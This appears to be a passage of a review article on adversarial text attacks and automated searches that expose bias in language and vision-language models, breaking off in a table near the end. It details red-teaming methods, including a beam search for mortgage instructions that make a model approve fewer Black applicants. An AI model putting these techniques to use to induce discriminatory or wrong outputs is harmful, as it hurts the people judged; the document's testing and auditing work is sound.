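Ye and colleagues open their paper on gender bias with an example of a typo attack. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of four or more letters, leaving the first and last letters in place, so that "noise" became "nosie". They scored German-to-English translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. One system's score fell from 34.22 to 3.39. This was a stress test rather than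 a search, because the program made its swaps without using any information from the translation system.

Typos still lower the accuracy of much larger models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in 10% of the words in questions on reading, common sense and arithmetic. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 85.8% with swapped letters and to 81.5% with slips to a neighbouring key. With its reasoning mode on, keyboard slips lowered accuracy further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the way models split text into tokens, which breaks misspelt words into unusual fragments.

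Typos lower scores in arithmetic partly because they can change the correct answer, as when a program swaps the digits of 14 to make 41. On school maths problems, four smaller models went from right to wrong in 77% of cases when the swap was in a number and in 33% when it wasn't. Typos have less effect on classification. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that Qwen models lost almost no performance on one classification task with 10% noise.

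Synonym attacks keep the spelling correct. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn to measure how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops. It starts with the word that matters most, gathers up to 50 close synonyms, and discards those that have the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. If a remaining synonym changes the label, the attack ends. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the synonym that lowers confidence most and moves to the next word. On short film reviews, this cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six, although many of these edits fail the stricter checks that Morris and colleagues applied later. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes BERT-Attack, which instead masks a word and uses BERT to generate replacements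 that fit the context.

Instruction-tuned models are vulnerable too. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes a synonym attack on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct that uses the model's stated confidence to judge which substitution came closer to changing its answer. The attack succeeded more often when it could replace more words. The same method might give a bias search a graded score for a chatbot that returns no probabilities, provided the chatbot's stated confidence tracks its actual confidence. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) notes that simple word and letter edits still cause failures in fact-checkers built on modern language models.

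A paraphrase attack can change the structure of the whole sentence. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network that rewrites a sentence to fit a grammatical template, such as a prepositional phrase followed by a subject and a verb phrase. A classifier correctly rated "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" negative but got "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" wrong. The researchers tried ten templates per sentence. For 41.8% of film-review sentences, at least one paraphrase turned a correct prediction into an incorrect one. Crowd workers gave the original label to only 77.1% of a sample of these paraphrases, so nearly a quarter of the apparent errors may not have been errors.

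Newer models keep roughly the same average accuracy when questions are reworded, but their answers to individual questions are less stable. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and several versions of Qwen 3, on paraphrases that both a language-model judge and a separate entailment test had accepted. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points. But for up to about 23% of questions, depending on the model and the question set, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across wordings. The study did not search for harmful wordings, so an attacker who did could expect to do more damage. *RoParQ* (2025) finds that larger models are generally more consistent across paraphrases, though gaps remain.

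### One sentence under four edits

Suppose a classifier rates film reviews, and the seed sentence is "The actress is convincing in a difficult role", which deserves a positive rating. The table shows what each type of program might return, with invented probabilities that the review is positive:

| Program | Edited sentence | With "actress" | With "actor" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | The actress is convincing in a difficult role | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
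| Typo attack | The actress is **covnincing** in a difficult role | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Synonym attack | The actress is **plausible** in a difficult role | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrase attack | **In a difficult role,** the actress is convincing | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Bias-guided search | The actress is **commanding** in a difficult role | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

The three older attacks succeed because each pushes a favourable review's score below 0.50. They would have worked equally well on a review of a man, and none of them needed to run the classifier on the "actor" version. The bias search fails by that standard, since both versions of its sentence still get the correct label, but it found that the classifier scores the same praise much lower when the performer is a woman.

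The methods compare as follows:

| | Typo attack | Synonym attack | Paraphrase attack | Bias-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | None if the typos are random, otherwise a wrong answer | Low confidence in the correct label | A wrong answer to at least one rewrite | A large gap between groups |
| Correct label | Needed to show an error | Needed to show an error | Needed to show an error | Not needed if both versions deserve the same answer |
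| Success | A worse answer | A changed label | A changed label | A large gap, or different labels within the pair |
| What changes | Letters | A few content words | Sentence structure | Unprotected words, plus the protected word during scoring |
| What must stay fixed | Readability and meaning | The seed's meaning | The seed's meaning | Everything but the protected word within the pair |
| Possible defence | Spelling correction | Detection of substituted words | Asking in several wordings | Neutral terms in place of protected words |
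| What a success reveals | Sensitivity to spelling | Sensitivity to word choice | Sensitivity to structure | Sensitivity to the group |

An ordinary attack can partly do without the correct label. *SEP-Attack* (2026) states the condition for a successful synonym attack as

f(X′) ≠ f(X), with d(X′, X) ≤ ε

where f is the model's prediction, X′ is the edited text, d measures how far the two texts differ, and ε is the limit on that difference. Jin and colleagues use a similar condition. The correct label does not appear in it, so an attacker could run such a search on unlabelled text and learn that the model is inconsistent, though not which of the two predictions is wrong.

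### Defences

Spelling correction gives only partial protection even against typos. Belinkov and Bisk put real misspellings into the text and ran Google's spelling checker before translating with Google Translate. The BLEU score for French rose from 16.7 to 21.4, still far below the 43.3 for clean text, and the score for Czech fell slightly. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a spelling checker recovered 30% of the performance that a small model lost to keyboard slips on reading questions, and 13% on arithmetic. It made both results worse when the typos were swapped letters, because it often changed a misspelling to the wrong word.

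A spelling checker would find nothing to correct in "The actress is commanding in a difficult role". Detectors of substituted words, such as *RTD-Guard* (2026), are designed to find tampering in fluent text, but a reviewer could have written this sentence, so it may contain no tampering to find. Blocking the sentence would also not correct any bias in how the model treats the actress.

A developer could instead replace both "actress" and "actor" with "performer" before passing the text to the classifier. This eliminates the gap for that pair but has no effect on typo attacks. It fails when a name or another detail reveals the person's gender, and it removes information needed to answer some questions.

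### What the pair objective adds

Zhang and colleagues tested the objective directly by comparing each of the two versions of ADF with the ordinary attack that supplied its edits. They compared the version that needs less computation with ASC (Adversarial Sequence Craft) and the other with HotFlip. The ordinary attacks consider only the original comment and try to change the label the model gives it, whereas ADF considers both members of the pair.

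The researchers counted the discriminatory inputs that each method found in 16 tests, among comments that had passed a plain swap of protected words:

| Edit method | Found with the ordinary objective | Found with the pair objective | Average increase per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASC | 1,758 | 2,105 | 22.11% |
| HotFlip | 4,198 | 4,947 | 18.18% |

The pair objective found more discriminatory inputs in every test with both methods, a modest but consistent advantage. The choice of edit method matters more, since ordinary HotFlip found about twice as many as the ASC version of ADF. Even ordinary ASC found over three times as many as random edits.

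Neither comparison isolates the objective perfectly. The ASC version of ADF ignores the pair when it chooses a replacement, and the HotFlip version also rewards edits that narrow the gap. A search without these flaws might have a larger advantage.

ADF's discriminatory inputs also differed less from the original comments than ASC's did, by 2.19 tokens on average compared with 2.63. The HotFlip versions of the two methods were almost equal, at 2.61 and 2.64. These figures are for race only, on a single network trained on Wikipedia comments.

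Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage geometrically. The two inputs in a counterfactual pair differ by only one protected word, so the model usually places them close together. An edit that pushes one across the decision boundary tends to push the other across too. Both labels then change, so the ordinary attack succeeds, but the classifier still treats the two groups alike.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose every edit raises both outputs by the same amount s, and the gap g between them is smaller than s. The outputs move towards the boundary in steps of s, and the labels differ only if a step leaves the boundary inside the gap. If the starting point is equally likely to lie anywhere within a step, the chance of this is

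chance of different labels ≈ g / s

With steps of 0.10, the chance is 20% for a gap of 0.02 and 60% for a gap of 0.06. This is also why ordinary attacks find so many discriminatory inputs by accident. They bring pairs to the boundary, where even a small gap can give the two inputs different labels. Comparing gap sizes instead of counting changed labels would probably favour the pair objective more strongly.

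### Edits that imitate a dialect

In the attacks so far, the edit is separate from the group, but some edits to standard English themselves signal the writer's background. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) presents Morpheus, a program that changes only the inflections of nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each such word, it tries the other forms (usually fewer than five) and keeps the one that most increases the target model's loss. Morpheus turned "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" into "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" The model answered "2018" to the original question but found no answer to the altered one.

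This is an ordinary attack, since it maximises the error against a known answer. But if the standard sentence x stands for one group of speakers and the altered sentence x′ for another, the gap between them is

gap = L(y, f(x′)) − L(y, f(x))

where L is the loss and y the correct answer. The second term stays the same throughout the search, so maximising the loss on x′ also maximises the gap. The same program is then both an ordinary attack and a bias search. It still needs the correct answer, because its purpose is to show that the model serves one group worse, not merely differently.

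Morpheus lowered the F1 score of a BERT question-answering model from 81.19 to 57.47 on answerable questions, while random inflections lowered it only to 74.13. The drop is evidence of linguistic discrimination only if real speakers write such sentences. Native speakers of US English judged that a second-language speaker could have written 42.82% of a sample of the altered questions, and that no human would have written 13.84%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus searches for inflections that lower the model's score rather than reproducing the errors second-language speakers make.

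The same objection applies to dialects. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes that variety as rule-governed. For example, speakers may leave out a form of "to be", as in "she fun". A program that picks the most damaging form of each word follows no such rules, so its results can overstate the harm to real speakers. Hand-written rules can understate the harm, as in a study the paper cites where inserting dialect features by rule lowered performance considerably less than human rewrites did.

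A tester can avoid unrealistic edits by translating whole question sets into a dialect instead of running a search. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) did this for several dialects. On questions that models had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points for a set of yes-or-no reading questions and by 7 to 20 points for a broad exam. The largest drops were mostly for Singaporean and African American English.

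Some of this drop may have nothing to do with dialect. The questions were chosen because the model got them right, so accuracy starts at 100% and a new wording can only lower it. Faghih and colleagues found that standard paraphrases also turn correct answers into wrong ones. A fairer test would paraphrase the same questions in standard English and subtract the resulting drop from the drop seen with dialect.

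Grammar correction could undo many of Morpheus's edits. Tan and colleagues agree that it would probably help, but warn that it would double the computing resources needed to run the system. An institution with little money might then accept worse service for minority users.

### Where the distinction blurs

A search guided by a bias score can use the same edits as a typo or paraphrase attack. Iyyer and colleagues chose their paraphrase templates without feedback from the classifier, but they suggested that such feedback could guide the choice. If the feedback were the counterfactual gap, the program would paraphrase the "actress" sentence, swap in "actor", and keep the template with the largest gap. It should paraphrase only once per pair, because if it paraphrased the two versions separately, the paraphraser might use warmer words for the man, and the gap would partly measure the paraphraser's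 own bias.

The search procedures can also be similar. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an evolutionary attack that resembles ExpGA's genetic algorithm but looks for wrong predictions.

An ordinary attack can still provide evidence of bias if the tester compares its results between groups afterwards. Suppose a synonym attack changes a classifier's label for 60% of favourable reviews of actresses, but for only 40% of the same reviews when "actress" is replaced with "actor". The classifier's correct ratings are then easier to overturn for women, even though the attack did not use a bias score.

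The result of a bias search can reflect general fragility rather than bias, so the search needs a neutral control, as a plain swap test does. The tester has to repeat the whole search with a neutral pair such as "film" and "movie", because the search can widen the gap for that pair too.

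## Searching for prompts and questions that expose bias

ADF, ExpGA and the older attacks all edit an existing text. A program can also write the whole prompt or question, using the bias score to guide the search. This gives the search more freedom because it doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an original text, but the search can also raise the score in ways that have little to do with bias, such as writing nonsense or telling the model to treat people differently.

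### Beam search on a masked model

In *Auto-Debias*, Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022) searched for short prompts that lead a masked language model to fill the same blank differently for men and women. A prompt consists of a group word, one to five connecting words and a blank, as in "she has a job as ___". The tester supplies pairs of group words, such as (he, she), and a list of stereotype words, such as "manager" and "receptionist", and the program searches for the connecting words.

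This reverses the masked-pronoun test, where the model sees the context and predicts the pronoun. Here it sees the pronoun and predicts a stereotype word, so each member of a counterfactual pair produces a whole list of probabilities. To reduce the difference between two lists to one number, Guo and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

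KL(P‖M) = sum over all words v of P(v) × log(P(v) / M(v))

P is the list of probabilities after "he", Q is the list after "she", and M is their word-by-word average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when P equals M and grows as they differ more. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no word in common. Hadj Kacem and colleagues ranked sentence pairs by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the JSD. For three or more groups, M is the average of all the groups' lists, and the JSD is the average of the lists' KL divergences from M.

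Suppose the list has only two words, and the search compares two prompts with these invented probabilities:

| Prompt | "manager" after "he" / "she" | "receptionist" after "he" / "she" | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.60 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.008 |

For prompt A, M is 0.60 for "manager" and 0.40 for "receptionist". KL(P‖M) is therefore 0.80 × log₂(0.80/0.60) + 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.40), or 0.132. KL(Q‖M) is 0.117, and the average of the two, the JSD, is 0.125. The probabilities differ four times as much in A as in B, but the JSD is about 16 times as large, so the score favours prompts with one big difference over prompts with several small ones.

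The beam search works as follows:

1. Score each of the 5,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia as a one-word connection, and keep the 100 with the highest JSD.
2. Add each of the 5,000 words to each of those 100, score the 500,000 results, and again keep the best 100.
3. Repeat until the prompts have five connecting words.
4. Collect the best 100 of each length, 500 prompts in all.

This requires scoring about two million candidates, whereas there are about 3 × 10¹⁸ combinations of five words. The search can miss a good prompt if its opening words score poorly by themselves.

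The search produces ungrammatical prompts. One of the five-word connections found for BERT is "united former feature right and", so the model has to complete "she united former feature right and ___". Guo and colleagues expected this, and note that the prompts contain words related to stereotypes, such as "professional" and "political". They used the prompts only to fine-tune the models towards equal completions, which lowered the models' scores on a standard bias test. The prompts would be less useful to an auditor, since nobody writes such sentences and a model's response to nonsense may not be a good predictor of its response to ordinary text.

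Guo and colleagues also state that their prompts are not adversarial examples. That seems right, because there is no original input that each prompt resembles, and the prompts have no correct answer.

The JSD has two weaknesses as a search objective. It ignores direction, so a prompt that makes "manager" more likely after "she" than after "he" scores as high as one that does the opposite. Like the masked-pronoun score, it can also be large when all the words it compares are very unlikely, if the program rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Ungrammatical prompts make this more likely, because a job title is an unlikely continuation of "feature right and". Requiring the words to have a minimum total probability before rescaling would also help with this score.

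The search can find only differences that involve words on the list. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that existing lists are short, and that no lists exist for some groups, such as those defined by education or income. They suggest building new lists from the model's completions of prompts like "the woman has a job as ___".

### Longer phrases and more natural prompts

Many stereotypes take more than one word to express. *General Phrase Debiaser* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept the beam search of Auto-Debias, with the same width, prompt length and 5,000 candidate words, but replaced the list of stereotype words with 624 phrases such as "mathematical theory" and "dance art". For mathematics, art and science, the program collected link phrases from Wikipedia pages and selected among them by comparing their embeddings with those of a few seed terms. The career phrases came from earlier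 work.

To score a two-token phrase, the program ends the prompt with two blanks and adds the model's raw scores for the two tokens. It then converts the totals for all phrases of that length into probabilities. Suppose there are only two phrases, "mathematical theory" and "dance art", and their totals after "he" are 9 and 8. Their probabilities are then 0.73 and 0.27. If the totals are swapped after "she", the JSD is 0.16. The program computes a JSD for each phrase length and each pair of group words, and the search maximises the sum. Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the prompts, which lowered the models' bias-test scores too.

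This method widens the range of stereotypes that a search can find, but its probabilities are rough. The model scores each blank independently of what fills the other, so "mathematical theory" gets the full probability of "theory" even if the model was predicting "music theory". The list also depends on the embeddings of the model under test, so the filter could miss a phrase that the model represents unusually.

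Neither search includes a fluency check. Two systems that look for bias in image generators use techniques that would carry over to text and could improve the search. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a beam search in which a language model proposes each next word, which keeps the prompts coherent. An ordinary beam search returns the same prompts every time, so this one picks its first word at random to vary the prompts between runs. *MineTheGap* (2025) uses an evolutionary search and adds random new prompts in every round to keep exploring.

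For large language models, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, consider fine-tuning methods like Auto-Debias increasingly impractical because of the time and computation they take. Their own search for bias triggers is also simpler. Auto-Debias fixes the stereotype words and searches for the words around them, while Lin and colleagues fix the sentence and search for the stereotype word. They put candidate words suggested by GPT-4 into templates such as "The gender of this ___ person is", average the model's probabilities for each group over the templates, and compute the entropy:

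H = −(sum over all groups d of p(d) × log p(d))

Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one group. In base 2, an even split between male and female has an entropy of 1, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 has 0.47. The adjectives with the lowest entropy for Llama 3.1 were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet". These are plausible stereotypes, but entropy, like the masked-pronoun score, doesn't subtract a baseline for a general lean towards one gender.

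### Searching for mortgage instructions

Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study applies beam search to an instruction-tuned model and requires the prompts to be readable. In its conventional audit, Gemma-3-12B-IT approved 27.27% of applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of otherwise identical applications with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in 22 of the 1,500 pairs. The model approved only the White applicant in 12 of these and only the Black applicant in 10, a difference well within chance.

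Tripathy and Buckmann then searched for underwriting instructions that would lower approvals for Black applicants and leave approvals for White applicants roughly unchanged. The search maximises

a − 0.15b

Here a is the average approval probability for White applicants minus that for Black applicants under the new instructions, and b is the absolute change in the White average from the original instructions. Suppose the new instructions raise the White average from 0.27 to 0.37 and lower the Black average to 0.10. Then a is 0.27, b is 0.10, and the score is 0.255.

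A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, writes the instructions. The search starts with the original prompt and six alternatives. In each of seven rounds, the larger model writes two variants of each surviving prompt, given earlier scores and some applicant profiles for which the best prompt produced no gap. The program scores each prompt on 75 random samples and keeps three, at most one from each line of descent, so that variants of one idea don't take all three places. A run tests only about 50 prompts, compared with two million in Auto-Debias, because a language model can write prompts suited to the task and so wastes fewer attempts than a program that appends arbitrary words.

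With only 75 samples, a prompt can score well by luck. To guard against this, Tripathy and Buckmann set aside 40% of the names and of the financial profiles before the search. At the end of each run, they tested the two best prompts on 500 new pairs from this reserve and reported the winner. The four runs gave these results:

| Run | Approval probability, White | Approval probability, Black | Gap | White approval rate (27.3% in the audit) |
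|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.101 | 0.272 | 37.6% |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.029 | 0.211 | 24.4% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.082 | 0.072 | 15.6% |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.177 | 0.018 | 19.6% |

The first two gaps are very large, and they hold for names and profiles that the search never used. Approval rates changed as much as the probabilities, so the gaps are in the model's decisions and not just its confidence. The results vary a good deal between runs. Tripathy and Buckmann correctly report that their procedure substantially lowered approvals for Black applicants in all four runs, but in the fourth run it lowered approvals for White applicants almost as much, so those instructions mostly made the model stricter with everyone.

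The approval rate for White applicants drifted in every run despite the penalty. Compared with the audit, it rose by about 10 points in the first run and fell by about 12 in the third, though the comparison is approximate because the applicants were different. The penalty is weak at a weight of 0.15, since one extra point of gap offsets the penalty for up to 6.7 points of drift. In the first run, more than a third of the gap in approval rates came from approving more White applicants. A heavier weight would bring the search closer to its stated aim but would probably produce smaller gaps.

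The large gaps are harder to interpret. None of the four prompts includes an open request for racial bias, and Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that prompting can bring out racial differences that the model represents internally. But the two prompts that produced the largest gaps drew attention to applicants' names, and the search found gaps of only 0.07 and 0.02 with prompts that did not. A model told to consider names may treat applicants differently because it is following the instruction, because it associates some names with poor credit, or both.

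If the gap comes mainly from the model obeying instructions, a bank can prevent it by reviewing the instructions its staff write. If it comes mainly from associations in the model, more innocent wordings might trigger it too, and the model itself needs correcting.

Two further searches could help distinguish between these explanations. One would look for instructions that lower approvals for White applicants. If the gaps were just as large, the model would seem easy to steer in any direction, with no particular lean against Black applicants. The other would look for instructions that divide applicants by something irrelevant, such as the first letter of their surname. This would measure how large a gap the model can produce just by following instructions. Tripathy and Buckmann searched in only one direction. They used names from within one racial group as a control when they altered the model's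 internal activity, but not for the prompts.

A simpler control is to rerun the test with neutral instructions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of hiring, did this because its prompt told models to use the full range of scores, which might have exaggerated small differences between groups. The check covered 4,100 résumés and four of the smaller models. The average disparity was 0.067 with the original prompt, 0.064 without the instruction, and 0.061 when the prompt said that identical candidates should get identical scores, so the instruction explains little of the disparity. In the mortgage study, by contrast, the gap is nearly zero with the neutral prompt, so it depends on the wording that the search found.

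### Judging answers in free text

A search over a chatbot's free-text answers has no approval probability to work with, so it needs another bias score.

In *Learning from Red Teaming*, Su, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measured bias as the difference in sentiment between a model's answers to a sentence and to its gender-swapped version. A rule-based classifier rates how positive each answer is, and the absolute difference between the two ratings is the reward for GPT-2 Medium, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to write the test sentences. This training raised the average difference between GPT-4's answers from 0.186 to 0.469, and between ChatGPT's from 0.187 to 0.455.

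Su and colleagues also penalized the generator for moving too far from its original style, but its sentences still evidently became odder and less varied. For the sentences aimed at GPT-4, perplexity (higher for less natural text) rose from 25.6 to 38.5, and a measure of overlap between the sentences rose from 0.238 to 0.418. Su and colleagues call this loss of quality and variety negligible, but the increases seem too large for that.

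Sentiment is also a crude measure of bias. A chatbot that cheerfully recommends nursing to women and engineering to men would show almost no sentiment gap. *Decoding Biases* (Kumar, Sahay and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model as the judge. One model writes statements likely to draw biased answers, then rewrites them for the other gender. The model under test responds to both versions, and GPT-4o rates the bias in each response from 0 to 5. The judge gap is the average difference between the ratings for the two versions. The ratings were not used to write new statements, although GPT-4 picked the roughly 500 most promising statements from a larger pool.

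For about 100 pairs per model, crowd workers also decided whether the two responses conveyed substantially different ideas:

| Model | Sentiment gap | Judge gap | Pairs that people found different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.202 | 0.69 | 26.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.183 | 0.67 | 15.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.216 | 0.67 | 9.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.246 | 0.593 | 9.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.165 | 0.559 | 9.1% |
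| GPT-4 | 0.203 | 0.517 | 5.1% |

Ranking the models by judge gap gives the same order as the crowd workers' judgements, apart from one tie, while ranking them by sentiment gap gives quite a different order. This is decent evidence that a judge is the better score, but it covers only six models, and Kumar and colleagues chose the pairs because the two automatic scores disagreed on them. Individual judgements were also much less reliable than the averages. Agreement among the crowd workers was between 0.01 and 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

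As with the résumé scores, averages can hide these differences. Mistral's responses averaged 0.88 for both the male and the female statements, but its judge gap was 0.67.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* makes the judge's rating the objective of a genetic search. One language model writes questions that a real user might ask, the model under test answers each version three times, and a judge sees all the answers together. The repeats reduce the risk of mistaking random variation for bias. The judge gives three ratings from 1 to 5, for the strength of the bias, how relevant the group is to the question, and how openly the answer acknowledges the bias. It also records whether the difference comes from a refusal to answer for one group, from 0 to 1. The program combines these into one number:

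fitness = bias × N(relevance) × N(acknowledgment) × (1 − 0.5 × refusal), where N(x) = (6 − x) / 5

With invented ratings, the formula works like this:

| Difference between the answers | Bias | Relevance | Acknowledgment | Refusal | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women get less ambitious career advice | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Men and women get different medical advice, as the question requires | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
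| The answer names a stereotype and discusses it | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| The model answers for one group only | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

The search saves questions with a fitness above 1.8, so it would keep the career advice and the one-sided refusal. Because the relevance rating lowers the score of a pair whose members deserve different answers, the objective includes part of the label-preservation check, though this part is only as reliable as the judge.

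The search ran against six smaller models and tried about 11,500 questions on race, 8,100 on religion and 5,100 on sex. After the researchers removed repetitive and faulty questions, 407 remained. They put these to nine other models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and more than 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one of them. In one question, a user who is one of a company's three founders asks for an email proposing a fair division of the shares. Grok 4 proposed 40% for a male user and an equal third for a female one. Average bias ratings were low, though. On the questions about sex, they ranged from 1.41 for GPT-5 to 1.95 for Qwen3-235B, where 1 means no bias. When typical first names replaced explicit statements such as "I am a female co-founder", average fitness fell by about 40%.

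Even a good judge's mistakes can outnumber the real cases that such a search finds. Suppose 1% of 10,000 questions draw biased answers, and the judge flags all of these but also 3% of the rest. The search then returns 100 real cases and 297 false ones, although the judge is right 97% of the time. A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet re-rate the answers to the questions about sex, and its ratings differed little from those of GPT-5 mini, the original judge, and were not consistently higher or lower. They also report that no question that had merely misled the judge remained after their own review.

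In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini judged 200 responses twice and gave the same stereotype label in 94% of cases. Most of the changed labels belonged to long answers with ratings close to the threshold. A search may turn up many results just above the threshold, so it should rate its results again before accepting them.

In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), the judge's labels agreed with the majority of human annotators at a rate of 0.79. Agreement rose to 0.97 after the annotators reviewed the labels they had disagreed with, this time with the judge's explanation. *DyMT-ESB* warns against reading the second figure as independent agreement. The annotators may have noticed something they had missed, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded them.

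### Questions about people in pictures

*DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The program shows the model an artificial picture of a person and asks about a harmful trait that the picture gives no evidence for, such as "Does this person have difficulty learning the latest technologies?" Only the picture conveys the person's age, race or gender, and the program asks the same question about two or three people who differ in that attribute. The model can answer yes, no or "cannot determine", so the test doesn't need a judge. Only "cannot determine" counts as correct, and accuracy is the share of answers that choose it.

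The search has two stages. In the first, a language model, Qwen3-32B, writes 2,000 sets of questions and picture descriptions. Li and colleagues then fine-tune it on the results to make questions that drew a yes or no more probable and questions that drew only "cannot determine" less probable. They do this twice, with 2,000 new sets each time. In the second stage, another copy of Qwen3-32B rewrites each question three times, each time based on how the model under test answered the previous version, while the pictures stay the same.

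For questions about age, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | First questions | After tuning | After three rewrites | Three rewrites without tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 91.4% | 83.1% | 46.0% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.0% | 80.3% | 40.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91.1% | 82.0% | 51.3% | 79.4% |

The last column comes from an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. For InternVL3-8B, tuning alone lowered accuracy by 8.3 points and rewriting alone by 21.2, but the two together lowered it by 45.4. Tuning therefore seems to produce questions that rewriting can more easily make harder, so it contributes more than its small effect alone suggests.

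Li and colleagues also gave the questions written for InternVL3-8B to four other models. Accuracy after the rewrites was 29.2% for InternVL3.5-8B, 31.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 50.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 78.4% for the larger InternVL3-38B. They take this as evidence that different models share some biases. But two of the models did worse than the search's original target, and the rewriting and tuning stages transferred very differently. Tuning lowered the original target's accuracy by 8.3 points and the other models' by less than 3, while the first rewrite alone cut the accuracy of InternVL3.5-8B from 85.9% to 31.1%. Tuning seems to find weaknesses of a particular model, while rewriting makes almost any small model commit to an answer.

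Shared bias is one possible reason for that. Another is that the rewritten questions make "cannot determine" a less natural answer. In one example, the question about learning technologies becomes a story about a technology class that ends with "Would the volunteer expect this person to need more help than the others?" Answering yes about an old person could reflect the model's own stereotype, or a prediction that a typical volunteer would hold that stereotype. The prediction may well be correct.

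Li and colleagues checked by hand a sample of 500 questions each on age, race and gender, and judged that 95.2% measured a harmful bias and had "cannot determine" as the right answer. The sample came from candidates for a benchmark that combines questions from all stages of a separate search against five models. The pass rate could be lower for the final rewrites, whose wording has moved furthest from the original.

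A more basic problem is that the score counts any committed answer as bias, even one that is identical for all groups. Suppose two models answer the question about technology for three pictures:

| | Young person | Middle-aged person | Old person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | No | No | No | 0% |
| Model B | Cannot determine | Cannot determine | Yes | 67% |

Model A answers without evidence but treats all three people alike, making the charitable assumption about each. Model B applies the stereotype only to the old person. Model A scores as more biased on DeepBias's measure. Strictly speaking, the search objective is therefore not a bias score, because it can rise even when the difference between groups does not. The search rewards questions that make a model guess, so some of the fall from 91.4% to 46.0% may come from guessing that has nothing to do with age.

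The model answers every question for each picture, so the existing data can separate differences between age groups from unsupported judgements the model makes regardless of age. Comparing how often it answers yes for each age group would give an ordinary counterfactual gap, which the search could maximise instead of the present score. The present score is still useful as a measure of unsupported judgements about people, which can do harm even when a model makes them about everyone.

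The newest models in the study guess much less. On the combined benchmark, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash each chose "cannot determine" about 91% of the time, compared with 94% to 97% on the original questions. The search did not target any of these three models, and one that did might find more questions that make them guess. It would take a lot of computation, since the experiment on one small model took about 176 hours on a GPU.

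## What an input found by search says about the model

A search returns the input with the largest gap among the hundreds or millions that it tried. An auditor usually wants to know something broader than how the model handles one input, such as whether it tends to treat women worse than men. One large gap doesn't show this, because a search that tries enough inputs will find one even if the model is fair. The score may also have little to do with how the model behaves when people use it.

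### The largest of many small gaps

A model with no tendency to favour men or women still has a gap that varies from sentence to sentence, because the words differ. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, about two-thirds of them lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

Let Φ(m) be the chance that one draw from a standard normal distribution is below m. The chance that n independent draws are all below m is then Φ(m)ⁿ. For 1,000 draws, this equals one half when Φ(m) is 0.9993, which makes m about 3.20. The average of the largest draw is a little higher, at 3.24 standard deviations. A search over 1,000 sentences should therefore expect a top gap of 3.24 × 0.05, or 0.16. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

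| Candidates tried | Expected largest draw, in standard deviations | Expected largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
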